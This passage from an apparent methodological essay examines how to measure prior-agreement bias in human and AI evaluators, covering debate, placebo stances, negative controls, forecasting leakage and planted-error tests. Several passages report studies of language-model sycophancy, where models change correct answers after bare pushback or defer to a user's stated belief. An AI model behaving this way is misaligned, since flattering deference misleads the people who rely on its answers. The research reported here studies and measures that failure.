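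Average accuracy can hide opposite shifts among judges, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show. The average fell by just 1.5 points with debate, while judges with a true prior became slightly more accurate and judges with a false one slightly less. Those shifts could be chance. When Carro and colleagues tested the model on a related question instead of the one debated, the shifts were larger and unlikely to be chance, although they did not adjust those two tests for the number of tests they ran. On the related question, debate pushed each group further towards the belief it was given, widening the gap between them from 74 to 91 points while the average moved by less than one.

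Consultancy, by contrast, cut the gap from 81 to 54 points mostly by making judges with a true prior less accurate. Reporting only average accuracy would make both methods look like they had little effect.

AI judges also differed in how they responded to debate. With a false prior, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%. A correction that works with one model as judge could therefore make results worse with another.

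### People who agree with the right answer may simply know more

A central weakness of the four-cell design is that it confounds judges' prior answers with their knowledge. Once researchers fix the true answer and the advice, they can vary agreement only by comparing different judges. Right advice agrees with the judges who were right at first, and they probably know more about the subject than those who were wrong. People who know more should also be better at recognising right advice.

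An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the judges are well informed. Their first answers are right 80% of the time, and they accept 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The other half are poorly informed, with first answers that are right 40% of the time, and they accept 75% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. Nobody in either half pays any attention to whether the advice matches their first answer. The four cells still show gaps:

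| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Wrong advice | 60% | 43% | 17 points |

The gaps come entirely from which judges end up in each cell. Two thirds of the judges who were right at first are well informed, compared with a quarter of those who were wrong. Both gaps are in the direction that bias would produce, so averaging the two rows doesn't remove them. They are a little over half the size of the 15- and 30-point gaps in the COVID-19 data, even though the invented judges have no agreement effect.

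Researchers can control for general differences in knowledge by asking each person about many claims, so that the same people appear in all four cells. This doesn't control for differences in one person's knowledge across topics, such as knowing a lot about masks and little about vaccines. Researchers can also compare judges who were equally confident at first, but some of those judges may have better reasons for their confidence than others.

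A cleaner solution is to keep the judge's knowledge the same and change either the prior or what agrees with it. With people, researchers can change which conclusion a set of figures supports, as some experiments have done by showing officials the same data table under different labels.

Researchers could not separate the human judges' real priors from their knowledge, but they can assign priors to AI judges directly. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before debates. The copies told to hold true beliefs and those told to hold false ones were the same model with the same training, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the gap between them. But the copies may have been acting out their assigned beliefs without holding them. The model was told to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave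 strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models traded off these two instructions.

### Rating advice before anyone knows the answer

Another drawback of items with recorded answers is that evaluators may have heard the answer or look it up. Researchers can avoid this by asking about events that have not happened yet. Suppose a region is about to run a trial in which some districts, chosen at random, contract out elder care. Officials read and rate memos that predict the result, and the researchers lock the ratings. When the results come out a year later, the researchers put each memo in the row for right or wrong predictions.

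The locking matters because people are good at explaining results they did not expect. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, recalls that nobody foresaw how radical Gorbachev's reforms of the Soviet Union would be. Afterwards, conservatives said that American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said that the failing Soviet economy would have forced it anyway. Almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Officials who rated the memos after the trial could likewise explain its result to fit what they already believed.

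Locking the rating is not enough, since people can also argue about whether a forecast failed. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock's chapter on expert judgment, describes one group of studies that followed experts in real time as events appeared to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. These studies examined how far those who got it wrong defended their beliefs. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two of the classic defences, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. It also notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

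An official who agreed with a memo that turned out wrong could say that the contractors needed another year to find savings. If officials make such excuses only for memos they agreed with, the bias that locking the ratings kept out returns when the predictions are scored. So the researchers also need to decide, before the trial starts, what would count as a right prediction. "Contracting out might raise costs" is too vague, while "There is a 70% chance that audited spending per client will be higher in the contracted-out districts by next December" leaves much less to argue about.

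A record of locked predictions also shows whether a real official's confidence is well calibrated. The 53-point gap in the earlier example depends on that assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock summed up the main finding of a long study of political experts by calling them "pretty seriously overconfident."

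### A good forecast can be unlucky

Suppose memo A gives a 70% chance that contracting out will raise costs, memo B gives 40%, and 70% is the correct probability. There is then a 30% chance that costs won't rise, in which case B gets the better Brier score despite its worse forecast. If the memos gave these same probabilities for each of many independent trials, B would still be ahead 15% of the time after ten trials and 4% after 25.

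Luck also makes evaluators look less discerning than they are. Suppose half the memos are careful and turn out right 70% of the time, while the rest are guesswork and turn out right 50% of the time. Evaluators accept 80% of the careful memos and 40% of the guesswork. They therefore accept 63% of the memos that turn out right and 55% of those that turn out wrong. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 8 because many careful memos turn out wrong. A researcher who took the smaller difference for poor judgment would underestimate *a*, the response to quality in the rating model.

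More outcomes help only if they are reasonably independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would score very well or very badly depending on that one event. Similarly, if all the trial districts face the same rise in care workers' wages, they may all report higher costs, and every official who already distrusted contractors will appear to have judged the memos well. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event decides the result.

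### Leaked answers can look like a successful correction

Waiting for results takes time, so researchers often test AI forecasters with *backtests*. They ask a system to predict, as of some past date, events that have since taken place. A backtest only works if the system doesn't already have the answer, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways it might.

The answers to some questions can be inferred from their inclusion in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could only have scored the question by 2025 if the answer was "no". At least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset had this kind of problem, and at least 10% in another.

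Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. A model may also have training data from after its official cutoff date, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after that date or using only events from after the model's release.

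In a test of prior-agreement bias, a leak does particular harm. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe partial leakage with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *w* is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that the leaked information moves the forecast. The remaining squared error is (1 − *w*)² times the original, so a leak with *w* = 0.5 removes 75% of the squared error.

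The formula also implies that a leak of equal strength brings AI judges with different priors closer together. Suppose that, without a leak, one judge would give an event a 75% chance and another would give it 45%, and the event happened. A half-strength leak moves them to 87.5% and 72.5%. Both are now more accurate, and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 15. A good correction should produce the same changes, so a researcher who had just applied one could mistake the leak's effect for the correction's.

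The usual check for leaks is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff date and treat better results on older questions as a warning sign. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model's training data is more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones.

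They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never separate this effect from leakage, however many questions researchers add. Researchers need outside evidence, such as results from a similar model whose cutoff is too early for it to have seen the answers. If both models' accuracy changes by the same amount between the older and newer questions, there is no sign of leakage.

Human evaluators have no cutoff date, and researchers cannot make an official forget how a well-known reform turned out. Studies of people must therefore use obscure past questions or wait for the answers to new ones.

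### Many policy questions never get an answer

Some answers may not be known for months or years. A memo about costs over five years can't be fully checked until the five years are up, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the system that wrote it. First-year costs would be known sooner, but they may be a poor guide to the five-year total, since a contractor may bid low to win the work and raise its prices later.

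Other questions stay open however long anyone waits. One is whether contracting out will cost *this* municipality more than keeping the service public. If the municipality contracts out, its accounts will show the cost, but nobody will observe what the public service would have cost. *Forecasting Tournaments* makes the related point that predictions beginning with "all else equal" assume a condition that is never met outside a laboratory. A randomised trial solves this problem for the average across participating districts, but an official can still argue, perhaps correctly, that their own municipality is different.

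The questions that do get answers are therefore an odd selection. In ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, about half of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, according to its creators' count, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Researchers can generate more questions from news reports, but these are often questions nobody would have thought to ask, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

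The selection also affects how strong the priors are. Carro and colleagues note that the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political issues, often have no objective answer. They chose unfamiliar topics partly to study weaker priors. When someone gives up a vague impression about supersonic aircraft, we learn little about how they would treat a memo attacking a political commitment.

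Researchers can narrow the gap by splitting a policy question into parts. Costs, waiting times and the number of complaints will all eventually be on record, and officials have strong views about them. But the official in the example also thinks that a municipality *should* look after its own elderly residents, and researchers cannot score that belief against the results of a trial.

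## How do placebo stances separate bias from other effects?

Researchers can find out whether a belief distorts how an official reads a table or a memo, even when nobody can score the belief as right or wrong. To do so, they need to know what result their measurement gives when the belief is irrelevant to the choice. Suppose officials who favour public provision also tend to favour "Supplier A" over "Supplier B" without being told which supplier is public. Politics cannot explain that preference, so something else must, such as a habit of choosing the first option. A label like "Supplier A" is a *placebo stance*, and any agreement effect that appears with it is a fault in the measurement.

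### The logic of a negative control

Epidemiologists call such a check a negative control. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination and hospital stays among older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season. But the difference was nearly the same before the season started, when there was little flu to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

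*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) takes its two conditions for a valid negative control from a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues that popularised the term in epidemiology. The control must have no causal connection with the thing under study, and it must share the same sources of bias. In a study of flu vaccination, hospital stays before the flu season meet both conditions, because a person's general health affects them all year round. Lightning injuries would meet only the first, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people would suffer them about equally often even if one group was healthier.

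Political scientists call the same idea a placebo test. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2024) sorts these tests by whether the researcher changes the treatment, the outcome or the population. Its main example is a study of whether Russian television news influenced voting in Ukraine. The researchers checked whether the signal for Russian *sports* channels also predicted votes, whether the news signal predicted the share of Russian speakers (which broadcasts could not have changed), and whether the news signal predicted the votes of people with satellite television, who did not depend on that signal. A study of officials could likewise swap the political labels for neutral ones, ask a question that the labels cannot affect, or show the labelled table to people with no opinion about contracting out.

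How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends on two probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a false alarm when the measurement is sound, and *p*₁ the chance of an alarm when it is faulty. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the measurement is sound or faulty, and *p*₀ is 5%. If the test would catch a faulty measurement 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 83%. If the test would catch it 15% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 53%.

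### Skin cream and the minimum wage

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, used neutral labels to test staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DfID). A total of 2,878 people responded to their survey. The researchers gave about a fifth of them a table like this one:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 |
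| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, but the cream looks good because 223 is by far the largest number in the table. The other respondents saw the same four numbers in a table about the minimum wage. The rows were for places that had or had not raised their minimum wage, and the columns gave the number of places where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen. For half the people who saw each version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

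With the skin-cream labels, 65% of people answered correctly. With the minimum-wage labels, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

Most of this 20-point drop seems to be something other than the agreement effect. To look for that effect, Banuri and colleagues also asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as an incentive). Each step towards 10 made a correct answer 1.4 percentage points more likely when the table showed the incomes of the poorest falling after a minimum-wage rise, and 1.6 points less likely when it showed them rising. Across the whole scale, that is a change of about 13 or 14 points.

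A rough calculation from these figures suggests that even people given the table that best fit their politics would have been right only about 55% of the time when incomes fell and 47% when they rose. The corresponding skin-cream figures are 72% and 58%. So the minimum-wage version was harder for people of any politics. It had a more complicated introduction, about a reform that let local governments set their own minimum wage, and it described an observational study instead of an experiment. In the rating model, the political labels came with a lower *a* as well as a positive *b*.

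Even without the placebo, swapping the column headings rules out the explanation that people who accept inequality are simply better at arithmetic. If they were, they would have done better with both minimum-wage tables, but they did better with one and worse with the other. The skin-cream placebo provides evidence against another explanation, that egalitarians are optimists who tend to pick the hopeful answer about both incomes and rashes. In that case, their errors would show the same pattern for the skin cream, but views on inequality had no significant relationship with accuracy in either skin-cream group.

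Unfortunately, the skin-cream groups were small. The analysis of ideology had 235 and 241 people in them, against 939 and 921 in the minimum-wage groups. Judging by the published coefficients and p-values, a relationship as strong as the one for the minimum wage would have reached significance in either skin-cream group less than one time in five. Finding no significant relationship there therefore raises a 50% belief in the measurement to about 54% at most. The difference between the minimum-wage and skin-cream results could be due to chance, even though only the minimum-wage result is significant. The case for an agreement effect here rests mainly on the swapped headings, and on the difficulty of explaining why politics would affect how people read a table about rashes.

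### Did discussion help?

Banuri and colleagues also tried a correction at an annual retreat for DfID economists. In the morning, 81 people answered the minimum-wage question alone. Before the afternoon session, the researchers randomly paired people who had seen the same version and asked each pair to discuss the question and answer it again. Three people had left early, so there were 39 pairs. Accuracy was 12% higher after discussion.

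The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases* (2018), a short summary of the project, reports this under the heading "Debating and exchanging ideas with others improves accuracy." The experiment can't establish that debate caused the improvement, because everyone was seeing the question for the second time. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain it.

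Even if discussion did raise accuracy, it may not have reduced bias. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of reading the table correctly. Then 75% of random pairs contain at least one person who has the right answer and can show the other how to get it, so accuracy could rise from 50% to as much as 75% without anyone becoming less biased. The retreat's other exercise fits this explanation. People chose between a safe and a risky medical treatment, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. There was no right answer for one partner to demonstrate, and discussion did not reduce the effect of the wording.

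A better test would have had some people answer twice without discussion and given some people in each condition the skin-cream table. If discussion reduces bias, it should weaken the link between ideology and errors about the minimum wage. If it only helps people work with percentages, it should improve answers about the skin cream just as much.

### Subtracting the placebo reading

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, explain why studies of real politicians need placebo groups. Researchers cannot randomly assign political attitudes, and those attitudes may be correlated with skill at reading numbers. They can, however, randomly assign whether the attitudes are relevant to the comparison people are asked to make. In one of the paper's experiments, Danish city councillors compared parents' satisfaction with either a public and a private school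 or, in the placebo group, "School A" and "School B".

The results show why "not significant" is a poor substitute for zero. Moving from the strongest support for private provision to the strongest support for public provision changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −3.5 when the private school was better and by +2.8 when the public school was. In the matching placebo groups the changes were −0.8 and +0.8. Neither was significant, and Baekgaard and colleagues concluded that attitudes did not matter there. But both are in the direction that bias would produce, and they are about a quarter of the size of the labelled results. The true placebo effect could be anything from nothing to a little over half the labelled one. (It was probably chance, since a parallel experiment on road maintenance showed no such pattern.)

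Their main analysis subtracts the placebo result from the labelled one, so it does not depend on the placebo effect being zero. The differences are −2.6 and +2.0, both still significant. Gazvoda's *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) argues for going further, with a statistical model that uses placebo results to correct the main estimate and its uncertainty.

Eggers and colleagues point out that a placebo test works if a fault in the main measurement would also show up in the placebo. Subtracting the placebo result from the main one requires the stronger assumption that the fault is equally large in both.

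### A correction that backfired on politicians

Christensen and Moynihan (2020) combined placebo labels with a correction in an experiment on 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the Danish public. The councillors are responsible for elder care and regularly have to decide whether to contract it out.

All participants saw satisfaction figures for two elder-care suppliers and said which performed better. The raw numbers were hard to compare, but they worked out to 83.0% satisfied clients for one supplier and 74.7% for the other. In the placebo groups, the suppliers were called A and B. In the other groups, one was municipal and one was private, and the researchers varied which did better. Some people who saw the political labels were also told in advance that they would have to justify their answer with an argument suited to someone who thought the other supplier was better.

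Attitudes to public provision were strongly related to accuracy when the suppliers had political labels, but not when they were called A and B. The table shows the predicted share of correct answers for people at the two extremes of these attitudes.

| | Most congenial figures | Most uncongenial figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
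| Citizens, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Citizens, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answer made the councillors significantly more biased. It seems to have had the intended effect on citizens, who got better at reading uncongenial figures and hardly any worse at reading congenial ones. The evidence for the citizens' improvement is weak (*p* = 0.09), but the two groups' responses differed significantly.

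Carelessness does not explain why the councillors became more biased. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors and 1,063 citizens, Christensen and Moynihan timed how long people kept information about two schools open on the screen. Having to justify an answer made councillors spend 21% longer on the information and citizens 15% longer, though the citizens' increase narrowly missed significance. Reading time would therefore be a bad way to check whether this correction had worked. Edwards and Smith found that people put extra effort into refuting what they disbelieve, so the councillors may have spent some of the extra time doing that.

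Experience in office may explain the backfire, which appeared among councillors who had served for at least five years but not among those elected the year before. Interest in politics does not seem to be the cause, since the most politically interested citizens improved the most. In their written arguments, the veteran councillors tended to cite the satisfaction data when it suited them and more often brought up other considerations, such as equity, when it did not. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to treat a demand for reasons as a demand to defend their position. They looked into this only after seeing the main result, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

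The design has a gap because nobody had to justify a choice between suppliers A and B. The requirement to justify a choice also added "and why" to the question of which supplier performs best. Some councillors may have taken that as an invitation to argue about public services instead of reading the table. A placebo group with the same requirement would have shown whether it affected people's arithmetic or their willingness to guess, but probably not whether it led councillors to answer a different question.

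A developer who tried this correction on ordinary members of the public would have reason to adopt it, but it could make ratings worse if the developer then hired experienced politicians to rate policy memos. Because a result from one group is only weak evidence about another, developers have to test a correction on the kind of people who will do the rating.

### Stances assigned at random

Researchers have more freedom when they study AI systems, because they can randomly assign the user's stated belief. For example, they could add either "I favour public provision" or "I favour contracting out" to each request for a memo. Because the choice is random, the stance cannot be related to how hard the question is or how much the user knows. They could also add a separately randomised placebo, such as "I prefer summer holidays" or "I prefer winter holidays". If the memo's recommendation changes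 with the holiday preference, the system is reacting to something other than the user's politics.

Random assignment doesn't show whether a reaction to the *real* stance is bias. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests with invented user profiles can confuse sycophancy with personalisation. For example, a user who favours public provision may reasonably want more detail on how to improve the public service. The invented users may also be unlike real ones.

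Irrelevant labels can have large effects on AI judges. In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of answers that came from the same source but carried placebo labels. Three of the five moved towards the favoured side by 0.42 to 0.49, where 0 means that the judge ignored the label. Of the two corrections the paper tested, PBP cut the movement to 0.01 or less in every judge, while SCoT raised it to between 0.56 and 0.69 in four of the five. A study that tested SCoT only with meaningful labels could easily have missed this increase.

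Sometimes the best placebo is a challenge with no stance. If a model changes its answer after a user says "I think that's wrong", it may be responding to the user's opinion or just to being questioned again. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If a user's disagreement made the same models change 50%, the opinion itself might account for only 4 percentage points.

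Even that subtraction may be too simple. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the same answer with and without a line of pushback in eleven frontier models. The models' ranking by how much they gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge. A bare challenge is therefore not just a weaker form of disagreement, and researchers should report results for both kinds of pushback alongside the replay without pushback.

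### The same belief from somebody else

Another control keeps the opinion and changes who holds it, as Atwell and colleagues did when they compared "I believe" with the same belief attributed to a named stranger. This rules out a model reacting only to the content of the opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that models defer more to "I believe" than to "They believe", and that the user's claimed level of expertise made little difference. The second result is a useful extra check because reasonable deference should depend on whether the user knows anything about the subject.

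The control is sensitive to wording. When Atwell and colleagues replaced "believes" with "thinks" for one small model, the stranger's opinion moved it slightly in the wrong direction (−0.11). With "is pretty sure", the same opinion moved it by 0.25 in the expected direction. The user's opinion had a much larger effect in both cases, but a study measuring a smaller effect could get a different answer by changing only the verb.

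Developers could adapt this control for human raters to separate the two routes to sycophancy. They would randomly assign raters to see a conversation in which the user says either "I favour contracting out" or that a neighbour favours it. If raters give more credit for agreeing with the user than with the neighbour, the extra credit is probably courtesy towards the user. It can't come from the raters' own opinions of contracting out, because random assignment balances those across the two groups. As with AI models, mentioning the neighbour's view may hint at the user's own, so the comparison may understate the courtesy.

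### Shuffling the priors

An agreement effect can also arise by chance, especially with few raters. To find out how easily, researchers can keep the ratings fixed and shuffle which beliefs are assigned to which raters. Suppose eight officials each rate two equally good memos, and we subtract the contracting-out memo's rating from the keep-public memo's rating.

| Officials | Difference in rating |
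|---|---|
| Four who favour public provision | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Four who favour contracting out | 1, 0, −1, −2 |

The first group favours its congenial memo by 2 points on average and the second by half a point, so the agreement effect is 1.25 points. There are 70 ways to assign four "public" and four "contracting out" labels to eight people. Only two produce an effect this large in the expected direction. One is the real assignment, and the other swaps the labels of the two officials whose difference was 1. If the labels had nothing to do with the ratings, an effect this large would occur 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time. With more raters there are too many arrangements to list, so a computer draws several thousand at random. The resulting spread of effects is called a *null distribution*.

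Shuffling individuals assumes that they are independent. Suppose the four officials who favour public provision all work in one office and the other four in another. Any difference between the offices, such as a manager's harsh comment about one memo, would look like an agreement effect. Researchers should shuffle the labels by office instead, but with only two offices, there are just two ways to assign them.

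Eggers and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. Achen and Bartels had argued that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties, with a p-value of about 0.01. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without any shark attacks. They found a statistically significant effect in 27% of them, when about 5% would be expected by chance. In 32% the effect was larger than the original, which suggests a p-value of 0.32 instead of 0.01. Coastal counties often move together politically for reasons unrelated to shark attacks.

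A rating study could copy this approach by asking officials about irrelevant preferences, such as tea or coffee, and calculating an "agreement effect" for each. It would need dozens of these preferences. Bots and colleagues note that the original work on this kind of calibration used 37 negative controls in one case and 67 in another. They also warn that calibration reduces false alarms but misses more real effects.

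Shuffling can't show why priors and ratings are related, because it breaks every link between them at once, including links that Bayesian reasoning would justify and links that arise because one side knows more. A tiny p-value therefore rules out chance but no other explanation.

### When the placebo misleads

A placebo stance fails if raters care about it. Suppose researchers replace "municipal" and "private" with the invented names Northside Home Help and Sunrise Care Ltd. Many officials will guess which one is the private company, so their politics will affect the placebo ratings. If the real bias is 2 points and the placebo picks up 0.5 points of it, researchers who subtract the placebo reading will report a bias of 1.5 points. Eggers and colleagues raise the same worry about the Ukrainian study, because sports broadcasts have influenced politics in other countries.

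A placebo can also fail because of a problem that the real test doesn't have. For instance, the letter A may remind people of a top grade, an advantage that disappears when the suppliers are called municipal and private. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, stress that a biased control does not prove that the main result is biased, and that a control may also look clean because two biases cancel out.

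For example, in a comparison of suppliers A and B, officials who favour public provision might be both better at percentages and more inclined to pick the top row. When the better supplier is in the bottom row, their skill helps them and their habit hurts them, so they may do no better or worse than anyone else, and the placebo test passes. When the better supplier is in the top row, both tendencies help them and the problem becomes visible, so it is worth running both versions.

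A fault that depends on the subject itself is harder to separate from bias. Some officials may have read real surveys about municipal and private care, and answer from memory instead of from the table. They have no memories of suppliers A and B, so the placebo gap is zero. With the real labels, the same officials show a gap that mixes knowledge with favouritism, and the placebo result can't show how much of each there is. A closer placebo would help, such as two municipal suppliers from different towns, because it keeps the subject of elder care and removes only the choice between public and private.

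Researchers rarely explain why their control should share the faults of the main test. In a review of 184 papers with negative controls, cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% did so, and 43.5% did not specify which bias they were looking for. Researchers also have an incentive to run a weak test, because a small, noisy placebo group will usually pass. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend registering placebo tests in advance, and Bots and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what result will count as null.

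## Do evaluators still miss planted errors in advice they agree with?

Researchers can test for prior-agreement bias without knowing which conclusion is right. They can put a *planted error*, a deliberate mistake such as a wrong sum, into a memo on elder care. The sum is wrong whatever the best policy is, so if officials notice it less often when they like the memo's conclusion, they are showing prior-agreement bias.

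### The same mistake on both sides

Suppose a memo compares two home-care services. The first spent €1,600,000 on 400 clients, or €4,000 each. The second spent €1,260,000 on 350 clients, or €3,600 each, but the memo gives this figure as €4,600 and so wrongly recommends the first service as cheaper. The recommended service is municipal in half the copies and private in the other half. Everything else, including the division error, is the same in every copy.

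A broken inference can be reversed in the same way. The memo might argue that one type of service is better because complaints fell in towns that have it, although its own table shows complaints falling just as fast everywhere else.

Researchers record each official's prior before showing any memo, assign the versions at random, and count how many officials report the error. The justified gap is close to zero, because officials' beliefs about public provision don't help them check a division. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of the four-cell design, since officials who read the version they agree with know as much as those who read the other.

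To test a correction, researchers repeat this with officials who have been through it, using new memos if the officials are the same. They also need a group that gets the new memos but no correction, because practice alone may help. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) describes a trial of this kind that tested training rather than a correction for bias. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to one of two training courses or to no training. Every reviewer received the same three test papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor planted errors.

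### A misprint in 1977

One of the earliest results on this question was accidental. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to assess a short paper, and 67 did. The journal promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for schoolwork. Critics argued that rewards undermine a child's own interest in a task.

The invented paper described an experiment on that question, with preschool children and puzzles. All reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported rewards, some saw the same graph with two labels swapped so that it counted against rewards, and others saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results. Mahoney converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

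| | Results support rewards | No results shown | Results count against rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation on publishing | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers who noted the misprint | 25% | 36% | 71% |

The misprint was in the methods section, which described eight children divided into groups of three. Reviewers who saw results could also see data for 12 children. The difference between 25% and 71% is large, but it comes from only 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. A standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.047, which would have been 0.11 if one more reviewer of the congenial version had mentioned the misprint.

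The two groups with ambiguous results are another reason for caution. One group read a discussion that favoured rewards and the other read one that opposed them. Here, 54% of those whose discussion matched their views noted the misprint, compared with 29% of those whose discussion contradicted them, which is the opposite of what bias would produce.

Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking about them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that the groups were small, that reviewers of the same version often disagreed, and that chance differences between the groups could have produced the gaps. Boudreau seems right to treat the study as a demonstration that this bias is possible rather than a measurement of its size.

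The middle column shows an early trial of hiding the conclusion, a correction that Mahoney suggested. Reviewers who saw no results gave the methods a middling score, but only 36% of them mentioned the misprint. That figure is not quite comparable with the others, because these reviewers had one clue to the misprint and the others had two. Hiding the conclusion can remove a reason to read some memos more carefully than others, but it doesn't necessarily make evaluators read any of them carefully.

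### Five planted errors in a surgical trial

Emerson, Warme and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2010. They invented a clinical trial of antibiotics given around the time of surgery and wrote two versions of the report, deliberately planting the same five errors in both. The treatment reduced infections in the "positive" version but not in the "no-difference" version. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals returned 210 reviews.

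| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, stresses that the two versions had identical methods sections. Reviewers reported only 17% of the planted errors in the no-difference version and 8% in the positive version.

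The effect on recommendations may have depended on the journal. The conference abstract in Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009) reports that 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a later experiment in which Elson and colleagues gave 127 conference reviewers an invented abstract with no planted errors. A significant result raised its score modestly, by about 1 point on a 10-point scale.

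Emerson and colleagues varied the result but did not measure what each reviewer believed. A surgeon who already thought the antibiotics were useless would have agreed with the no-difference version. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers are less critical of positive results, but it is evidence of prior-agreement bias only if most of the reviewers expected the treatment to work.

Evaluators may also notice an error without mentioning it. Boudreau makes this point about a 1998 study by Baxt and colleagues, in which 203 reviewers failed to mention 68% of the major errors in a fake paper, although only 15 of them recommended accepting it. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws may see no need to list a fourth. Reviewers who like a paper may also leave out a small error to be kind, in which case part of the gap in Emerson's table comes from what they chose to write, not what they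 noticed.

Researchers can check by asking officials afterwards whether the cost per client was correct. That question should come last, because it changes how people read. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a similar effect in language models. The models found few flaws when Liu and Shah asked for a general review of a paper, but did better when told to look for errors.

### Better detection or more complaints?

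Every manuscript in Mahoney's and Emerson's experiments contained an error. This leaves open whether reviewers of the uncongenial versions were better at finding errors or just complained about more things. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It needs two numbers:

- The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of flawed memos that the official flags as flawed.
- The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of sound memos that the official flags anyway.

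The official's ability to tell flawed memos from sound ones is then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. An official who flags flawed and sound memos equally often has a *d*′ of 0. Someone who becomes more willing to complain, with no change in ability, will have a higher *H* and a higher *F* but the same *d*′.

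Suppose officials flag only 30% of flawed congenial memos, and two different corrections both raise this to 70%.

| Congenial memos | Flawed memos flagged | Sound memos flagged | *d*′ | All memos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 60% |
| After a correction that improves reading | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 80% |
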